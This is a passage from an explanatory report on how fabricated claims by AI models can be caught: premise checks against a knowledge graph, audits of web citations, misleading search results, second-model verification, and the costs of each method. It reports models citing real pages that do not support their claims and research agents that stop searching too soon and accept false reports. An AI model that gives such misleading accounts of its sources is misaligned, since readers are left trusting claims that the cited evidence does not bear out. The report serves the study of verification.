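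2. A program finds the most similar fact in a knowledge graph.
3. GPT-4o mini judges whether the question conflicts with that fact.
4. If it does, the program adds a note to the question saying that it contains a false premise.

Qin and colleagues report that this reduced fabrications on art questions from KG-FPQ. For every false premise in that set, the graph contains a true version that contradicts it, but it contains none for the Liverpool talk. Because the method treats a question as valid unless it finds a conflict, it would probably accept the question about the talk. A stricter version could flag every premise that the graph does not confirm, but it would also flag many real events that the graph leaves out.

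### Citations that lead to real pages

A citation seems to solve the problem of the failed search by telling the reader where the record is. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested this with research reports that 14 models wrote after searching the web. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was about the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. The results for four of the models were:

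| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Citations became less reliable when the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150. The share of claims their citations supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to pages on the right topic.

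The figures for support may be too low. If several sentences came before a citation, the program assumed the citation covered all of them, which the model may not have intended. A language model also judged whether each page supported the claim, and such judgements vary widely. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, one program flagged 28.8% of 2,000 claims as unsupported and another flagged 11.0%. Both flagged the same claim in only 8.7% of cases.

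Other audits give different rates of supported claims, depending on the model, the subject and how strictly the auditor defines support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of real biomedical papers by three open models. Only 37.4% of the papers fully supported the claim, while 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% were the wrong paper, so a working link alone is weak evidence that a claim is supported. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier test in which the share of supported claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search.

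A citation for the Liverpool talk could lead to a real biography of Lennon. The title alone might reassure a reader, but a search of the page for "Liverpool" or "1972" would find no talk. The citation would then give no reason to believe the claim, though the claim could still be true, since models also attach the wrong sources to true statements.

### When search results repeat the fabrication

A search can find a page that repeats the fabrication, perhaps because its author copied a chatbot's answer. The more often false claims get repeated, the less finding a page should raise belief that the event happened. Suppose that 80% of real events of a certain kind have a web page. If 20% of invented ones do too, finding a page should raise belief from 50% to 80%. If 60% of invented ones do, it should raise belief to only 57%. Further pages add no evidence if they all copied the first.

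*DRNOISE* (2026) tested how well AI research agents cope with misleading search results. In each task, the agent had to work out the correct answer from several records, while a false report stated a wrong answer directly. The agent solved only 12 of 100 tasks. It solved 63 when a report that stated the truth directly replaced one of the indirect sources. GPT-5.4 solved 91 when it received all the records together with the false report, and all 100 without the false report. The model could therefore usually resolve the conflict once it had the evidence, but the agent often stopped searching too soon.

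An event that never happened resembles the hardest version of this test. A page repeating the claim that Lennon spoke in Liverpool would state it directly, but there is probably no page stating that he did not speak there that day. The evidence against the claim is indirect, such as when he moved to New York and why he avoided travelling abroad.

Older sources are useful here because a newspaper from March 1972 cannot have copied a chatbot. OpenFC's search tool similarly removes pages published after the claim it is checking. But a date limit does not remove older hoaxes, such as the April Fool's joke about microscopic bees that Google's AI Overview repeated.

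### What a second model adds

Asking another model is an easy check, but its value depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 30% of fabrications. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 9%. If the second model misses 60% of the fabrications that the first one missed, both will miss 18%.

Different models tend to make the same mistakes. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study of 71 models which found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Their own experiment used a "Tribunal", in which some models quote evidence for and against a claim and another model audits the quotations. Replacing a Qwen auditor with one from Google's Gemma family made no real difference. The share of correct definite verdicts went from 79% to 77%, and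 the Tribunal's errors were no more independent of those made by a single Qwen model.

This seems to conflict with the results of Tan and colleagues, who detected more repeated errors using a second model. But their verifier could draw on different facts from its training, whereas the Tribunal's models all had to judge the same passages. If a search has found nothing about an event, a second model that reads the same results has no new evidence. It is more likely to help if it searches different sources or has learned a fact that conflicts with the claim.

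### Costs and blind spots

The methods differ greatly in cost, and each tends to miss a different kind of error:

| Method | Approximate cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for the event | one or more searches | invented events of a kind that rarely leaves a record |
| Searching for a conflicting fact | one or more searches | invented events that conflict with nothing on record |
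| SAFE | 94 searches and 125 model calls per answer | false connections between true claims |
| ElementCheck | 21 searches and 26 model calls per answer | false connections between sentences |
| OpenFC | 9 searches or page visits per claim | probably many claims that lack evidence |
| Checking the premise | one graph lookup and two extra model calls | premises that the graph does not contradict |
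| Opening the cited pages | one page per citation | errors in the pages themselves |
| Asking a second model | one model call | errors that both models make |

Some systems save money by checking fewer claims. *EAVer* (2026) has a model rate its confidence in each claim and search only if a group of related claims includes one with medium or low confidence. This avoids searches for facts the model has learned well, but it also skips errors the model makes with high confidence. EAVer's "unsupported" label also covers claims the evidence merely fails to confirm, so it does not distinguish false claims from undocumented ones.

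Spending more on models that read the same evidence brings only modest gains. In the experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, one small model labelled 186 of the 300 claims correctly. Taking the majority verdict from five runs, with the passages in a different order each time, raised this to 196 but used about five times as many tokens. The Tribunal cost nearly as much as the five-way vote and got only 164 right, mainly because it often declined to decide. For a single doubtful event, the money is probably better spent on more searching, first for a fact that would make the event impossible and then for the event itself in a source that would have recorded it.
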